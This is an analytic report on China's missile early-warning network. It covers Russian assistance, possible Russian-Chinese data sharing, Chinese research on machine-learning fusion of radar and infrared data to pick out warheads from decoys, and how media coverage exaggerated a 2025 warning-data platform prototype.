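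Putin's speech can also be read mainly as a statement about the partnership. In the same appearance he described relations with China as "an allied relationship", a term that Beijing avoids. Peskov also said more about the friendship than about the system. Trenin sees a practical motive as well, since military technology was one of the few fields in which Russia was still ahead, and sharing it helped Moscow balance a relationship that was tilting towards Beijing. Felgenhauer adds that if China went on to buy Russia's S-500 missile-defence system, Russia could influence the design of the combined Chinese network and earn billions from it.

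Other Russian specialists thought the help was small. Stefanovich judged in 2019 that it was "likely limited to consultancy services". Baklitsky warned against overrating it. He expected China to build the system in any case, pointing out that the Pentagon had repeatedly reported that China wanted warning satellites.

The documented facts fit this last view best. They are one modest contract, some modelling, and studies that were still unfinished a year later, alongside a Chinese satellite programme that was already under way. These facts are compatible with a political motive for the announcement, and they don't rule out advice that saved Chinese engineers years of work. Undisclosed later deliveries could change this assessment, but nobody has produced public evidence of any.

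Chinese comment is scarce and gives little help in choosing between these views. Putin spoke during a week-long national holiday in China, and the foreign ministry could not immediately answer reporters' questions. On 18 October 2019 China's ambassador in Moscow, Zhang Hanhui, told reporters that the system would be defensive, that it would not harm other countries' security, and that the joint work was in its initial phase. In June 2020 a commentary in the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper close to the Communist Party, acknowledged Russia's help in words that closely followed Putin's. Neither the ambassador nor the newspaper specified which parts Russia was working on. The Chinese government was unlikely to disclose more, since it describes its probable warning satellites as communications tests.

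### Whether Russia and China share warning data

Receiving live reports from Russian radars is different from building a system with Russian advice. Live reports would help China watch the northern approach to its silos, where its own radar cover looks thinnest. The Carnegie Endowment article points out that stations in Russia's north could give China earlier warning of an American strike.

A radar in central Siberia, 2,000 kilometres north of the silos, would detect a warhead about 16 minutes before impact if it faced the right way, compared with ten minutes for a radar beside the silos. Satellites would then be the only source of warning for about 13 minutes instead of nearly 20. Sending the report from Russia to a Chinese command centre would use up some of the time gained.

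Experts disagree about what Russia would get in return. According to the Carnegie Endowment article, Russia would benefit from radars in southern and south-eastern China. Baklitsky thinks Chinese radars would add hardly anything to what Russia has, but Chinese satellites could usefully supplement Russian ones. China has since launched several more satellites that are probably for early warning, which strengthens his argument.

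In 2019 none of these writers thought data sharing had begun. Felgenhauer reported no immediate plans for a joint system, and Trenin found that the two armed forces were cooperating more but not integrating. Baklitsky thought an exchange of data on other countries' launches was still some way off. Stefanovich thought the two sides might be working on common protocols for exchanging data, a necessary first step.

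Russia and China have a 2010 agreement to notify each other of certain ballistic missile launches, so that neither is alarmed by the other's missiles. The agreement does not require Russia to tell China what Russian radars detect coming from America.

The Carnegie Endowment article compares a shared Russian-Chinese system to the American practice of passing warning data to Britain and France. Those countries are treaty allies of the United States, but China has no such treaty with Russia. If China relied on a Russian radar for its second confirmation of an attack, Russia could withhold or alter the data in a crisis. China could reduce that danger by using Russian reports to supplement its own sensors, and it would still gain some of the extra time.

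The best evidence of practical preparation is a series of joint missile-defence exercises. The early ones were computer simulations, which Baklitsky thought the two countries were already using to practise parts of a data exchange. The exercises have been rarer than some descriptions suggest. Baklitsky called them annual, and in October 2019 Stefanovich expected the third round soon, but the Chinese defence ministry counts a round in early December 2025 as the third, according to Business Recorder's *China and Russia hold third joint anti-missile drills on Russian territory* (2025). Two countries that depended on each other's warning data would probably want to rehearse more than once in six years, though they could do so in secret.

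The exercise followed talks on missile defence and strategic stability in November 2025. The two governments now take largely the same public position on these issues. In a statement of 8 May 2025, Putin and Xi Jinping criticised Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, for ignoring the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* contrasts this with the brief concerns in their earlier joint statements. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US*, report that the two leaders repeated the criticism at a summit in Beijing a year later.

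The fact that China and Russia both object to an American missile shield does not show that they share radar data. Officially, they are not allies. Their prime ministers' October 2026 communiqué, published by Xinhua as *中俄总理第三十一次定期会晤联合公报（全文）* (2026), repeats that the partnership is non-aligned and not directed against any third country. Sputnik's *Russia, China, US to Hold Dialogue on Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the following month both countries' presidents joined Trump in a declaration promising dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

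Leaked documents suggest that Russia and China cooperate more closely in secret. *Shooting Starlink* (Weiss, Dobrokhotov and Grozev, 2026) describes documents from secret Russian-Chinese military meetings, which an anonymous source first gave to the German magazine Der Spiegel. One is a protocol, signed in Moscow on 5 June 2023, for jointly developing a system to shoot down ballistic and hypersonic missiles near the end of their flight. The Insider, the Russian investigative outlet that published the article, matched nine of the Chinese delegates to a single airline booking for the first day of the talks, which is good evidence that the meeting happened.

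Pavel Luzin, a Russian military analyst quoted by The Insider, calls this class of technology "the holy of holies", which neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever wanted to share. The protocol covers interceptors and the command systems that direct them, and The Insider's account of it does not mention pooling early-warning data. But interceptors work better with tracking data from distant sensors, so a joint defence system would give both countries a new reason to exchange that data. The documents don't show how far the project got after 2023. The Insider cites travel records showing that senior participants kept flying between the two countries into 2025.

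### No known link to machine learning

None of these accounts connects Russia's help with the warning system to machine learning. Murakhovsky came closest when he said that China had spent several years studying the Russian system's algorithms, but he didn't describe them, and engineers can write all of a warning algorithm's rules by hand. Vympel's modelling software isn't evidence of machine learning either, since a program can simulate an attack without learning from data.

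Where the leaked documents mention artificial intelligence, China is the supplier. In 2023, a researcher from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences proposed that the two countries build swarming attack drones together, with Russia contributing battlefield experience and China contributing AI and mass production. Maggard (2026), in *A Marriage of Convenience?*, finds a similar shift in conventional weapons generally. Russian arms exports to China have fallen as Chinese industry has advanced, while joint research has continued, and Beijing appears to limit cooperation that doesn't serve its technological ambitions.

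## How Chinese papers combine infrared and radar data with machine learning

Chinese universities and military academies have published papers on using machine learning to recognise missiles since at least 2010. In machine learning, a program finds its own rules by adjusting itself to labelled examples, instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Most of the papers address how a program can pick out the warhead from the decoys and debris around it, using data from several sensors that observe the whole group.

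### From sensor reports to a warhead

Suppose a missile has released one warhead, a metal-coated balloon and some scraps of insulation, and an infrared sensor in orbit and a radar on the ground are observing them. Before a program can compare the two sensors' measurements, it has to convert them to the same time scale and coordinate system. An object in mid-flight covers about 7 kilometres a second, so if the sensors' clocks differ by a tenth of a second, the object appears about 700 metres from where it should be. The software therefore calculates where each object was at the same moment.

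Radar and infrared data are hard to map onto each other because a radar measures distance and direction, while a single infrared sensor measures only direction. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), from Harbin Engineering University and the Naval Aviation University, addressed this problem for faint targets at sea in *海上微弱目标雷达-红外多视角协同智能TBD技术*. They project the radar's distance and bearing measurements onto the infrared picture, so that signals from both sensors land on the same pixels.

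The software then groups the reports that appear to come from the same object. It usually predicts where each object will be next and assigns to it any report close enough to that position. If the balloon and the warhead are only a few hundred metres apart, the software may combine the radar measurement of one with the infrared measurement of the other and pass them to the classifier as a single object.

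Next, the software reduces the reports on each object to a few informative numbers, called features. For infrared sensors, Dai, Xu and Zhao, in *Infrared recognition technology and its development trend*, concentrate on temperature, the infrared image and radiation intensity. All three worked at the Academy of Equipment, a PLA school in Beijing. At long range the image is a single point of light, so the software must rely mainly on brightness and how it changes over time. A heavy warhead changes temperature slowly, but a thin balloon cools quickly when it passes into the Earth's shadow.

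Brightness also depends on an object's surface. *A Multi-Dimensional Feature Fusion Recognition Method for Space Infrared Dim Targets* (Zhang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) simulates warheads that start at about 300 kelvin (27°C) and radiate at 94 per cent of the physical maximum for their temperature. The simulated balloons start at between 200 and 300 kelvin and radiate at 50 per cent. Radiated heat also rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a square metre of warhead at 300 kelvin gives off about four times as much heat as a square metre of balloon at 250 kelvin. The attacker can cancel that difference by making the balloon bigger or putting a heater in it.

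Radar cross-section measures how large an object appears to a radar. It depends on shape, material and viewing angle as well as size, so a cone-shaped warhead can return a much weaker echo from the front than from the side.

The most promising features may be small movements. A warhead normally spins to keep its nose pointing the right way, and its axis can wobble in a cone like that of a spinning top, while debris tumbles. These movements shift the frequency of the radar echo in a regular rhythm, an effect called micro-Doppler. In *Research on the Discrimination of the Ballistic targets Based on MicroDoppler analysis*, Liu, Li and Du (2010) of Xidian University in Xi'an simulated the echoes from a missile and a decoy. They cut the echoes into short stretches and measured the frequencies in each one. Plotted over time, the frequencies form a picture, and many newer programs recognise radar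 targets by telling such pictures apart.

Finally, a classifier turns the features into a probability for each type of object, such as 80 per cent for a warhead, 15 per cent for a decoy and 5 per cent for debris.

### Where to join the data

Engineers can combine the infrared and radar data at any of three points in this process, and the choice affects what an operator can check later.

Raw-data fusion combines the sensors' measurements before software interprets them, as in the sea-target study by Sun and colleagues. It keeps all the data, including signals too faint for either sensor to report on its own. But it requires very exact alignment and fast communications, since every sensor has to send all its data. It is also hard to tell which sensor produced a detection once the signals are combined.

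Feature fusion combines the features extracted from each sensor's data into one list describing an object. The list might include a temperature of 300 kelvin, a radar cross-section of 0.05 square metres and a wobble every two seconds. A classifier can learn combinations that data from either sensor alone would not reveal, for example that a warm object with no wobble is probably a heated balloon. The classifier doesn't receive the original measurements, and it normally produces only one answer, so there is no separate radar result to look up.

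Decision fusion gives each sensor its own classifier and combines only the classifiers' conclusions. This discards most of the detail, and two pieces of evidence that would be convincing together may be lost because each was too weak to affect its own classifier's conclusion. But the method works well with very different sensors. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase*, combine decisions partly because different sensors produce features of different dimensions. They also account for how credible each sensor's recognition is.

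Decision fusion is the easiest of the three methods to reconcile with dual phenomenology, because it produces separate infrared and radar results before merging them. Designers would still have to show the operator both results. With the other two methods, they would have to build separate infrared and radar classifiers just to check whether the two sensors agree.

### What two agreeing sensors are worth

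Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a second sensor adds. It is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × infrared likelihood ratio × radar likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the object is a warhead before either sensor has reported, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours a warhead over a decoy. If 80 per cent of warheads but only 20 per cent of decoys would produce a certain infrared reading, the ratio is 4. If 60 per cent of warheads and 20 per cent of decoys would produce a certain radar echo, the ratio is 3.

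If the prior odds are even, or 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 1 × 4 × 3 = 12 to 1. That is a probability of 12 / (12 + 1), or about 92 per cent, compared with 80 per cent from the infrared reading alone and 75 per cent from the radar echo alone.

Even odds are a high starting estimate, though. If the missile released six decoys with its one warhead, the prior odds that any one object is the warhead are 1 to 6, and the same two readings raise them to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 per cent.

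The multiplication also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, so that a decoy which fools the infrared sensor is no more likely than any other decoy to fool the radar. A good decoy designer copies both the warhead's temperature and its wobble so that the same decoy fools both sensors. If every decoy that passes the infrared test also passes the radar test, the radar result adds no information, but software that multiplies the probabilities will still report 92 per cent.

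### Overruling the sensor that disagrees

Many Chinese papers combine sensors' decisions using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method related to Bayes' rule in which part of the belief from each sensor can be assigned to "don't know". When none is assigned there, the method multiplies the sensors' belief values for each type of object and rescales the results to add up to one.

Li, Zhou and Lin, in *A new method of ballistic mission target recognition*, a conference paper from 2015, tried to fix a weakness in this procedure. Li Changxi and Zhou Yan worked at the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan, and Lin Han at a college of Fujian Agriculture and Forestry University. In their first example, five sensors give probabilities of between 50 and 90 per cent that an object is a warhead, and only one goes above 55. Multiplication turns these lukewarm opinions into 98.4 per cent. In another example,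 one sensor disagrees with the other four:

| Sensor | Warhead | Decoy | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-surveillance radar | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Friend-or-foe interrogator | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Airborne early-warning radar | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Electronic support (listens for transmissions) | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Photoelectric sensor | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Because the method multiplies the sensors' figures together, a single sensor that gives a warhead zero probability reduces the combined probability to zero. The paper's program avoids this by setting that sensor's figures aside and consulting an expert system, which holds information such as prior intelligence and each sensor's location and performance. In the example, the expert system replaces the sensor's figures with a 75 per cent probability of a warhead, and the combined probability is then 97.1 per cent.

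The four sensors that favoured a warhead would have produced only 86.9 per cent confidence on their own. Adding one sensor that strongly favoured a decoy therefore raised confidence in a warhead by ten points, because of the expert system's override. The problem also comes largely from that sensor's reading of zero for a warhead, which no real sensor should report. If it had given 5 per cent for a warhead and 85 per cent for a decoy, ordinary multiplication would have produced 72 per cent for a warhead, with no override.

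The paper argues that an enemy may disguise a target or jam a sensor, but that most sensors in a mature air and missile defence system will agree. That is a fair assumption for a commander who has interceptors to spare and loses one if the program is wrong, but it would be dangerous in nuclear warning, where the sensor that disagrees may be the only one working properly.

The figures are invented, and the choice of sensors is odd. A friend-or-foe interrogator sends out a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer, but neither a warhead nor a balloon would reply. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to work out how to set the experts' level of trust. Like their paper, *Integrated Target Discrimination Model in Missile Defense System* treats disagreement as something to suppress. It weights each recognition method partly by how well its result agrees with the others, and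 it counts the suppression of outlying results in its simulation as a success.

### The MIMO-FNN papers

Two years later, the same three researchers and two colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network. *TemporalSpatial Sequential Fusion Recognition Method of Ballistic Missile Target* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) calls the model a multiple-input multiple-output fuzzy neural network (MIMO-FNN). Here, MIMO means that the network takes in several features from several sensors and produces a score for each type of target. Radar engineers also use the term for radars with several transmitting and receiving antennas. By 2017, Li also listed an affiliation with PLA Unit 66132 in Beijing.

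"Fuzzy" refers to fuzzy logic, in which something can belong to a category by degrees. An object at 280 kelvin might count as 0.7 "warm" and 0.3 "cool". A fuzzy neural network uses examples to learn what range each category should cover and how much each should count towards the answer. This suits noisy measurements, because an error of a few degrees changes the scores only slightly, instead of moving the object into another category.

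The network also combines results over time. It fuses the sensors' features into a result for the present moment, then fuses that result with the one for the next moment and compares the combined score with a threshold. If the score is too low, the network waits for more sensor reports and repeats the process. Once the score reaches the threshold, the program stops and outputs its decision.

Raising the threshold delays the program's decision. Suppose the odds of a warhead start even and double with each new set of reports, though the network doesn't necessarily combine results by multiplying them. A threshold of 95 per cent corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the program decides after five sets, when the odds reach 32 to 1. A threshold of 99 per cent, or 99 to 1, takes seven sets. If reports arrive every ten seconds, the higher threshold delays the decision by 20 seconds.

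However, repetition is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decoy that resembles a warhead in one set of reports will probably resemble one in the next, and a badly calibrated sensor will repeat its error every time. A program that treats each set as independent evidence can reach its threshold by counting the same mistake repeatedly.

Earlier papers had also combined results over time. In *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Infrared Ballistic Space Target* (2010), Liu, Lü and colleagues trained a network at the National University of Defense Technology that could identify objects while still tracking them. Its memory let it use the recent history of an object's infrared brightness. In *Research on Temporal-Spatial Information Fusion Model Based on DS Theory* (2011), which the 2017 paper cites, Hong, Gao and Li compared several ways of arranging fusion across sensors and fusion over time,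 and proposed a mixed arrangement that needed less computing for the same recognition rate.

Li and colleagues report that an experiment confirmed the model was effective and resistant to noise, but their abstract gives no accuracy figure and doesn't describe the data. Lin Han published a follow-up with Li Changxi and Chen Lijuan in the journal Modern Defense Technology in 2018. Richter and Tom describe both papers as attempts to fuse several sensors' measurements of a missile's characteristics into a single output, but they give no test results for either.

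### A three-page design from Korla

In 2021, Xue Guibin and three co-authors published a design for a ballistic missile recognition system. Their unit numbers connect them to the Korla test complex, making this the paper with the closest link to a working military site. Richter and Tom describe the design as an attempt to make detection faster and more automatic by fusing data from several sensors, but they don't name a machine-learning model or report an accuracy figure. At three pages, the article is one of the shortest, with room to outline a system but hardly to give a proper account of tests.

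The article matters because it comes from engineers at Korla, where China tests missile defences. They are among the few people in the country who might have recordings of real warheads and decoys in flight, and who could try a recognition program during an actual test. The article shows that people at the site wanted more automation in 2021, but it is unknown whether they built the system.

### What followed, from 2024 to 2026

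The machine-learning methods in the papers up to 2021 are now dated. Newer work uses larger neural networks and focuses more on jamming, noise and missing data. The older methods have still lasted surprisingly well, partly because they need fewer training examples.

A 2024 study by Zhang, Rao and colleagues describes a program for sorting objects into warheads, heavy decoys, balloons, light decoys shaped like the warhead, and debris. The team works mainly at the Shanghai Institute of Technical Physics, which makes infrared instruments for satellites. Like the MIMO-FNN, their program uses fuzzy logic and combines results over time, but all its data come from simulated infrared observations, each lasting 50 seconds with 25 measurements a second.

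The method classifies 88 per cent of the objects correctly. More importantly for missile defence, it identifies 97.5 per cent of the warheads and mistakes only 0.5 per cent of the other objects for warheads. It identifies only 61 per cent of the balloons, but most of its mistakes seem to confuse one kind of harmless object with another.

The authors then made the simulated conditions worse in four steps and compared their program with others. One was a dual-channel LSTM, a neural network that processes a signal step by step and retains information from earlier steps.

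| Conditions | Accuracy, fuzzy method | Accuracy, LSTM | Warheads found, fuzzy method | Warheads found, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 88.0% | 89.1% | 97.5% | 92.0% |
| Step 1 | 81.3% | 74.3% | 96.0% | 87.5% |
| Step 2 | 78.2% | 61.9% | 93.0% | 63.5% |
| Step 3 | 73.5% | 47.2% | 88.0% | 30.5% |
| Worst | 65.8% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 28.5% |

The neural network has slightly better overall accuracy than the fuzzy method in the best conditions, but in the worst it finds fewer than three warheads in ten. The fuzzy method's developers ran the comparison, and a network trained on poor data might have done better. The fuzzy method also misses more than a third of the warheads in the worst conditions, and nobody knows which row of the table is closest to a real attack.

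Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Infrared multi-sensor fusion recognition method based on ISVM-DS*, also use only infrared data, but from sensors working in several wavelength bands. Comparing bands helps because a single brightness reading can't distinguish a small hot object from a large cool one. The researchers come from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and a Beijing institute that designs air-defence missiles. Their program draws a boundary around the training examples in each band and uses the examples near that boundary to train a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the best dividing line between types of object. This version can be updated with new examples without retraining from scratch, which would be useful if an enemy introduced a new decoy. The program then combines the results from the different bands using Dempster-Shafer theory. The researchers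 report better accuracy, but they don't give the size of the improvement in the abstract.

Yang, Wei and Zhang (2024), of Nanjing University, apply machine learning to radar data in *Midcourse Ballistic Target Recognition Based on ResNet18-SVM*. They use ResNet18, a widely used image-recognition network, to extract features from pictures of micro-Doppler patterns. A support vector machine then makes the final decision, because deep networks performed poorly when examples were scarce. This raised the recognition rate by an average of 1.9 per cent over ResNet18 alone. Average precision at different noise levels was about 4 to 16 per cent higher than with three older image networks. All the radar echoes came from simulations of missile flight and of how radio waves reflect off the objects.

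Han, Feng and colleagues relied more fully on deep learning in *Ballistic target recognition based on multiple data representations and deep-learning algorithms*, a 2024 paper from the Air and Missile Defense College of the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an. They designed separate networks for different representations of radar data, including one that follows how the data change over time, and tested them on computed radar echoes.

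None of these four studies combines radar with infrared. The clearest recent examples that do come from naval warfare. In *MFA-Net*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed a network for target recognition with anti-ship missiles. It extracts features from radar, infrared and electronic-support data in separate branches and learns how much weight to give each sensor as conditions change. They also trained it on deliberately misleading inputs to make it harder to deceive. It scored 0.8531 on their own index, which combines accuracy, resistance to interference and speed, so the figure isn't comparable with the accuracies in other papers.

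In *HIFR-Net*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) present a network that combines infrared data with a radar range profile, which shows how strongly different parts of an object reflect along the radar's line of sight. They designed the network to keep working when one sensor's data are missing or the two sets don't line up. In *Radar-infrared feature fusion target recognition method with complex jamming*, Sun, Dou and colleagues (2026) fuse features from the same two kinds of sensor under jamming. Several of these researchers also worked on the sea-target study.

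A warning system would need this kind of robustness to missing sensor data, since its satellites and radars observe a missile at different times and an attacker would try to blind some of them. But if the network still gives an answer when a sensor is missing, operators may not notice the loss.

### Simulated missiles

Nearly every study that describes its data relies on simulation, from the early work on infrared brightness and micro-Doppler in 2010 to the deep networks of 2024. *Recognition of Ballistic Targets by Fusing Micro-Motion Features with Networks* also generated its own dataset. Simulation is cheap and provides thousands of correctly labeled examples, which no test range could supply.

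The drawback is that engineers train and test the program in the same simulation, so a high score shows only that it can detect the differences they put there. In the study by Zhang, Rao and colleagues, for example, warheads radiate at 94 per cent of the physical maximum and heavy decoys at 75 per cent. Both start in the same range of temperatures and make the same kinds of movement. A real warhead coated to radiate at 75 per cent would give off a fifth less heat than the simulated one and match the simulated heavy decoy on that measure. The attacker chooses the coating, and China may not learn of the choice until the missile is in flight.

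Nobody has data from a nuclear missile attack on China, because there has never been one, but China can collect other real data. It can record its own missile launches, including the intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead that it fired into the Pacific in September 2024. It has carried out several mid-flight interception tests since 2010, which would have produced radar data on real targets. It can observe other countries' tests from ships and satellites. Its probable warning satellite over the Indian Ocean was well placed to record the plumes of the missiles that Iran fired at Israel in 2024 and 2025.

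Militaries keep their best recordings of real missiles secret, so the open papers probably make Chinese engineers look more dependent on simulation than they are. But recordings of Chinese or Iranian missiles are of limited use for training a program to recognize an American Trident, a submarine-launched missile whose warheads and decoys were built by different engineers. In an American attack, the case that matters most, any recognition program would have to work the first time on objects it had never encountered.

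### Built mainly for missile defence

Most of these papers are intended for missile defence. Wei and colleagues introduce their subject as a problem for missile defence systems. Li and colleagues refer throughout their 2015 paper to the needs of air and missile defence, although two of them worked at an early-warning academy.

The simulated missiles sometimes also suggest a use in regional air defence. In *Ballistic missile target recognition technology based on track residuals*, Sun, Qin and colleagues (2026) study the differences between an object's measured path and its predicted one. Their simulation has one warhead and six decoys, and its coordinates put the missile 140 kilometres above north-western Saudi Arabia, less than 200 kilometres from the radar. The warhead moves at about 1 kilometre a second, far slower than an intercontinental one. This is a short-range missile in a regional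 war, and an air-defence unit would want to know which of the seven objects to shoot at.

A nuclear warning centre first has to distinguish an attack from a satellite launch, a missile test, a patch of glare or a software fault. The classifiers don't learn that distinction, because their training examples begin after a missile has released its warhead and decoys. The 2015 paper does include a category for "other", but all five categories in the study by Zhang, Rao and colleagues presuppose a missile. That study's "false alarm rate" of 0.5 per cent for warheads is the share of decoys and debris that the program mistook for warheads. It doesn't measure how often a warning system would report an attack that wasn't happening.

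The infrared sensors differ too. Objects at around 300 kelvin radiate most strongly at wavelengths near 10 micrometres, but satellites that look for rocket plumes usually watch much shorter wavelengths, where hot exhaust is brightest. The mid-flight infrared studies therefore assume sensors like those on low-orbit tracking satellites or interceptors, not those on the TJS warning satellites.

Some work does fit the warning task. Cai, Zheng and Peng (2006), in *Research on data fusion in ballistic warning simulation system*, built a simulated battlefield for testing ways to fuse data from infrared sensors and phased-array radars, though they too gave missile defence as the purpose. A more practical example is *Narrowband Radar Ballistic Missile Target Recognition Technology Based on SVM* (Wei and Cai, 2016), from the 38th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state company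 that makes radars. Narrowband radars are common for long-range warning but can't make out an object's shape. Wei and Cai used a support vector machine to sort targets by their paths and radar cross-sections into two groups, one containing the warhead and the other the spent missile body. The radar can then devote more of its time and power to the warhead group and direct a higher-resolution radar to it. The same sorting would help a warning centre by giving it a better track, and so a better predicted impact point, for the objects that matter.

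The two tasks also share equipment, and engineers who have learned to merge sensor data for interceptors may well do the same when they build a warning display. Richter and Tom reason in roughly this way when they argue that China's interest in fusion could weaken independent confirmation of an attack. Their worry about engineering habits is reasonable, but the recognition papers support it only indirectly. Those papers are mostly about choosing a target for an interceptor, and a program can pick out warheads very well without giving anyone a sound basis for launching a nuclear missile.

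## Linking the sensors and predicting a missile's path

Programs that recognise warheads need infrared and radar data brought together on one computer in a form it can read, and doing this is a separate problem for China's warning network. In 2025 a team led by Li Xudong, a senior engineer at the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology, published a paper in the journal Modern Radar on a "distributed early warning detection big data platform", a prototype that collects the output of China's existing warning systems. News sites in several countries soon presented it as a missile shield for the whole planet.

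The fullest account in English is The Star's *China deploys prototype of missile defence system with planet-wide coverage*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report that translates several passages of the paper. It says the paper was published on 2 September 2025, while Asia Times says July. The September date is better supported, because it is more specific and the report quotes the paper at length, whereas Asia Times mistakes the journal for a research unit of a state company. But journals often publish an article online and in print at different times, so both dates could be correct.

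### Gathering data from incompatible systems

Li's team describe their data as "fragmented, isolated and multi-format". Different suppliers built China's sensors in different periods and for different regions. One radar might record a target's distance and bearing from its own antenna, another its latitude, longitude and height, and a satellite only a direction and a brightness. The military links between sites are secure but have little capacity, and an enemy would try to jam them. The United States has much the same problem with Golden Dome. The Star quotes Dan Knight, of the American security firm Arcfield, as saying that the necessary data exist but are "just not in the right places".

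The team call their architecture "physically dispersed, logically unified". This generally means that the data stay on computers at many sites, but users can search them as one database. China Telecom has a civilian system that works this way. According to *Research and application of big data platform technology*, it maps datasets in separate computer clusters onto a single "virtual dataset", so an analyst can search it without knowing which cluster holds the data. A warning platform built this way would need software at each site to translate the local format into a common one. Li's team say their platform doesn't require anyone to overhaul the older systems.

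The platform moves data between sites using QUIC (Quick UDP Internet Connections), a set of rules for sending data over a network. Google developed QUIC more than a decade ago and ordinary web browsers use it, though The Star presents it as a key innovation. Its main advantage over TCP, the older standard, is how it handles lost data. TCP delivers everything in order, so one missing packet holds up all the data behind it. QUIC divides a connection into separate streams, so a launch alert in one stream can still get through if a piece of a large radar image in another goes missing. This makes QUIC a sensible choice for a congested or unreliable link, but it doesn't help if jamming has cut the link completely.

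### What the prototype did

According to the translation in The Star, the paper's central claim is that the prototype can distribute up to 1,000 data-processing tasks among its nodes and run them in parallel. A node is a site on the network with its own computers. A task could be converting a batch of radar tracks into the common format or comparing two lists of targets to find duplicates. Software called a scheduler assigns the tasks. Schedulers of this kind usually send a task to a node that has spare capacity, or to one that already holds the data, since a short program is easier to send over a slow link than a large file. If a node drops out, its tasks can go to another. The translated passages don't include the rule Li's team used to assign tasks or how long a task takes.

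Sharing work among nodes is ordinary data engineering. China Telecom's platform distributes an average of 80,308 tasks a day between regional and central clusters, using computers in eight provinces. Tasks per day and tasks running at one time are different measures, so the figures don't show which system is more powerful.

The team report that they tested the prototype "across multiple early warning and detection system nodes" and that it collected, processed and combined data from the nodes. They don't give the number of nodes, the delay or the error rate in the translated passages, and they don't describe a trial against a real or simulated attack.

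The platform collects information that existing systems have already processed. Li's team list target tracks, images, launch alerts, warnings of incoming threats and target identification results, all from the "top-level nodes" of those systems. The platform then combines these products and publishes them centrally for PLA headquarters. So if a program has labelled an object as a warhead, it probably did so before the information reached the platform. An officer at headquarters could still trace an alert back to a satellite or a radar if the platform records the source of each product, but it isn't publicly known whether it does.

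The researchers intend to train AI on the data they collect, but the published plan includes this only as a later use. Such data could matter a good deal because Chinese recognition studies rely heavily on simulated missiles. But a network trained on older systems' identification results would learn their mistakes too, unless someone had checked the labels.

### From a thousand tasks to a thousand missiles

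The confusion between missiles and tasks starts in the first report. The Star's version opens by saying that, according to the developers, the platform can monitor a thousand missiles fired at China from anywhere in the world. Further down, it quotes the sentence about a thousand tasks. Asia Times attributes the missile figure to the paper but doesn't quote the passage. The paper may make that claim somewhere, but the only figure of 1,000 that any of these outlets quotes directly from it is for tasks.

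A number of tasks can't be converted into a number of missiles. If each missile needed five tasks at once, 1,000 tasks would be enough for 200 missiles, but a single task might process a list of 500 tracks. The number of missiles a network can follow also depends on its sensors. Light takes 20 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres and back, so a radar that waited for each echo before sending the next pulse could take 50 looks a second at that distance. If it spent half its time searching for new objects and looked at each known one every ten seconds, it could follow 250 objects. Real radars can do better by sending new pulses before the old ones return, but better task scheduling elsewhere on the network doesn't give them more time or power.

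Later coverage dropped most of the remaining caution. Army Recognition's *China tests its own Golden Dome variant* specifies 1,000 American missiles in its headline and repeats the 1,000-task figure in the text. A summary of Interesting Engineering's *China deploys planetary defense prototype that can track 1,000 incoming missiles* (2025) does include "allegedly" in the body. NDTV's *Trump's Dream, China's Reality* calls the platform a planet-wide defence system, and Oneindia calls it operational. Bangla Outlook suggests that Beijing "may already be running a functioning planetary shield". It also quotes Li comparing his design with the American one, but the quotation doesn't appear in the South China Morning Post report.

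| Claim | Outlets | What the translated passages support |
|---|---|---|
| It tracks 1,000 missiles | Army Recognition, Interesting Engineering | It schedules up to 1,000 data-processing tasks |
| It covers the planet | The Star, NDTV | It combines data for "global" awareness, with no list of areas or sensors |
| It is a missile shield | Bangla Outlook | It collects and publishes warning data, and has no interceptors of its own |
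| It is operational | Oneindia | The team tested a prototype at several nodes |

The meaning of "global" is also uncertain. A translator could use it for either 全球 (worldwide) or 全局 (the whole of a system or situation). If Li's team wrote 全局, the claim of worldwide coverage may come from the translation.

The evidence supports only the much narrower claim that China has built a prototype for pooling warning data and tried it at several sites. The Star reports that the PLA has also deployed it, which is plausible for software, but the information comes from its developers. The platform adds no sensors, so connecting radars that face the Pacific doesn't let headquarters see over Siberia. It also adds no interceptors. An October 2025 article in Asia Times describes the platform as a prototype shield, but also cites a 2021 Taiwanese assessment that Chinese missile defence could protect only a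 few key areas, such as Beijing and the Three Gorges Dam. Even an enthusiastic Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times likens the platform only to a brain and nervous system, and calls China's hypersonic missiles the "fist".

A data platform could be more useful than a missile shield for an early-warning counterstrike. Logan and Saunders write that the posture requires, among other things, a command system that can process warning within minutes, and pooling sensor data would help to provide one.

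### Telling the next radar where to look

Some Chinese engineers want to coordinate the sensors themselves as well as their data. *A Design Scheme for Collaborative System of Netted Radar*, also from Modern Radar, proposes a system based on explicit rules. It would use China's BeiDou navigation satellites to synchronise the clocks of several radars, split each job into subtasks, and adjust the radars remotely as results come in. *Heterogeneous Task Cooperative Scheduling Architecture for Networked Radar* (2026) adds reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which software improves by trial and error, to divide searching, confirming and tracking among radars. It simulates a mass of drones and loitering munitions, so the results may not carry over to intercontinental missiles. In *A survey on autonomous coordination technology for radar networks*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026)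 report progress in both theory and equipment but also discuss technical bottlenecks that still hold up practical use. Several of them work at the Air Force Early Warning Academy.

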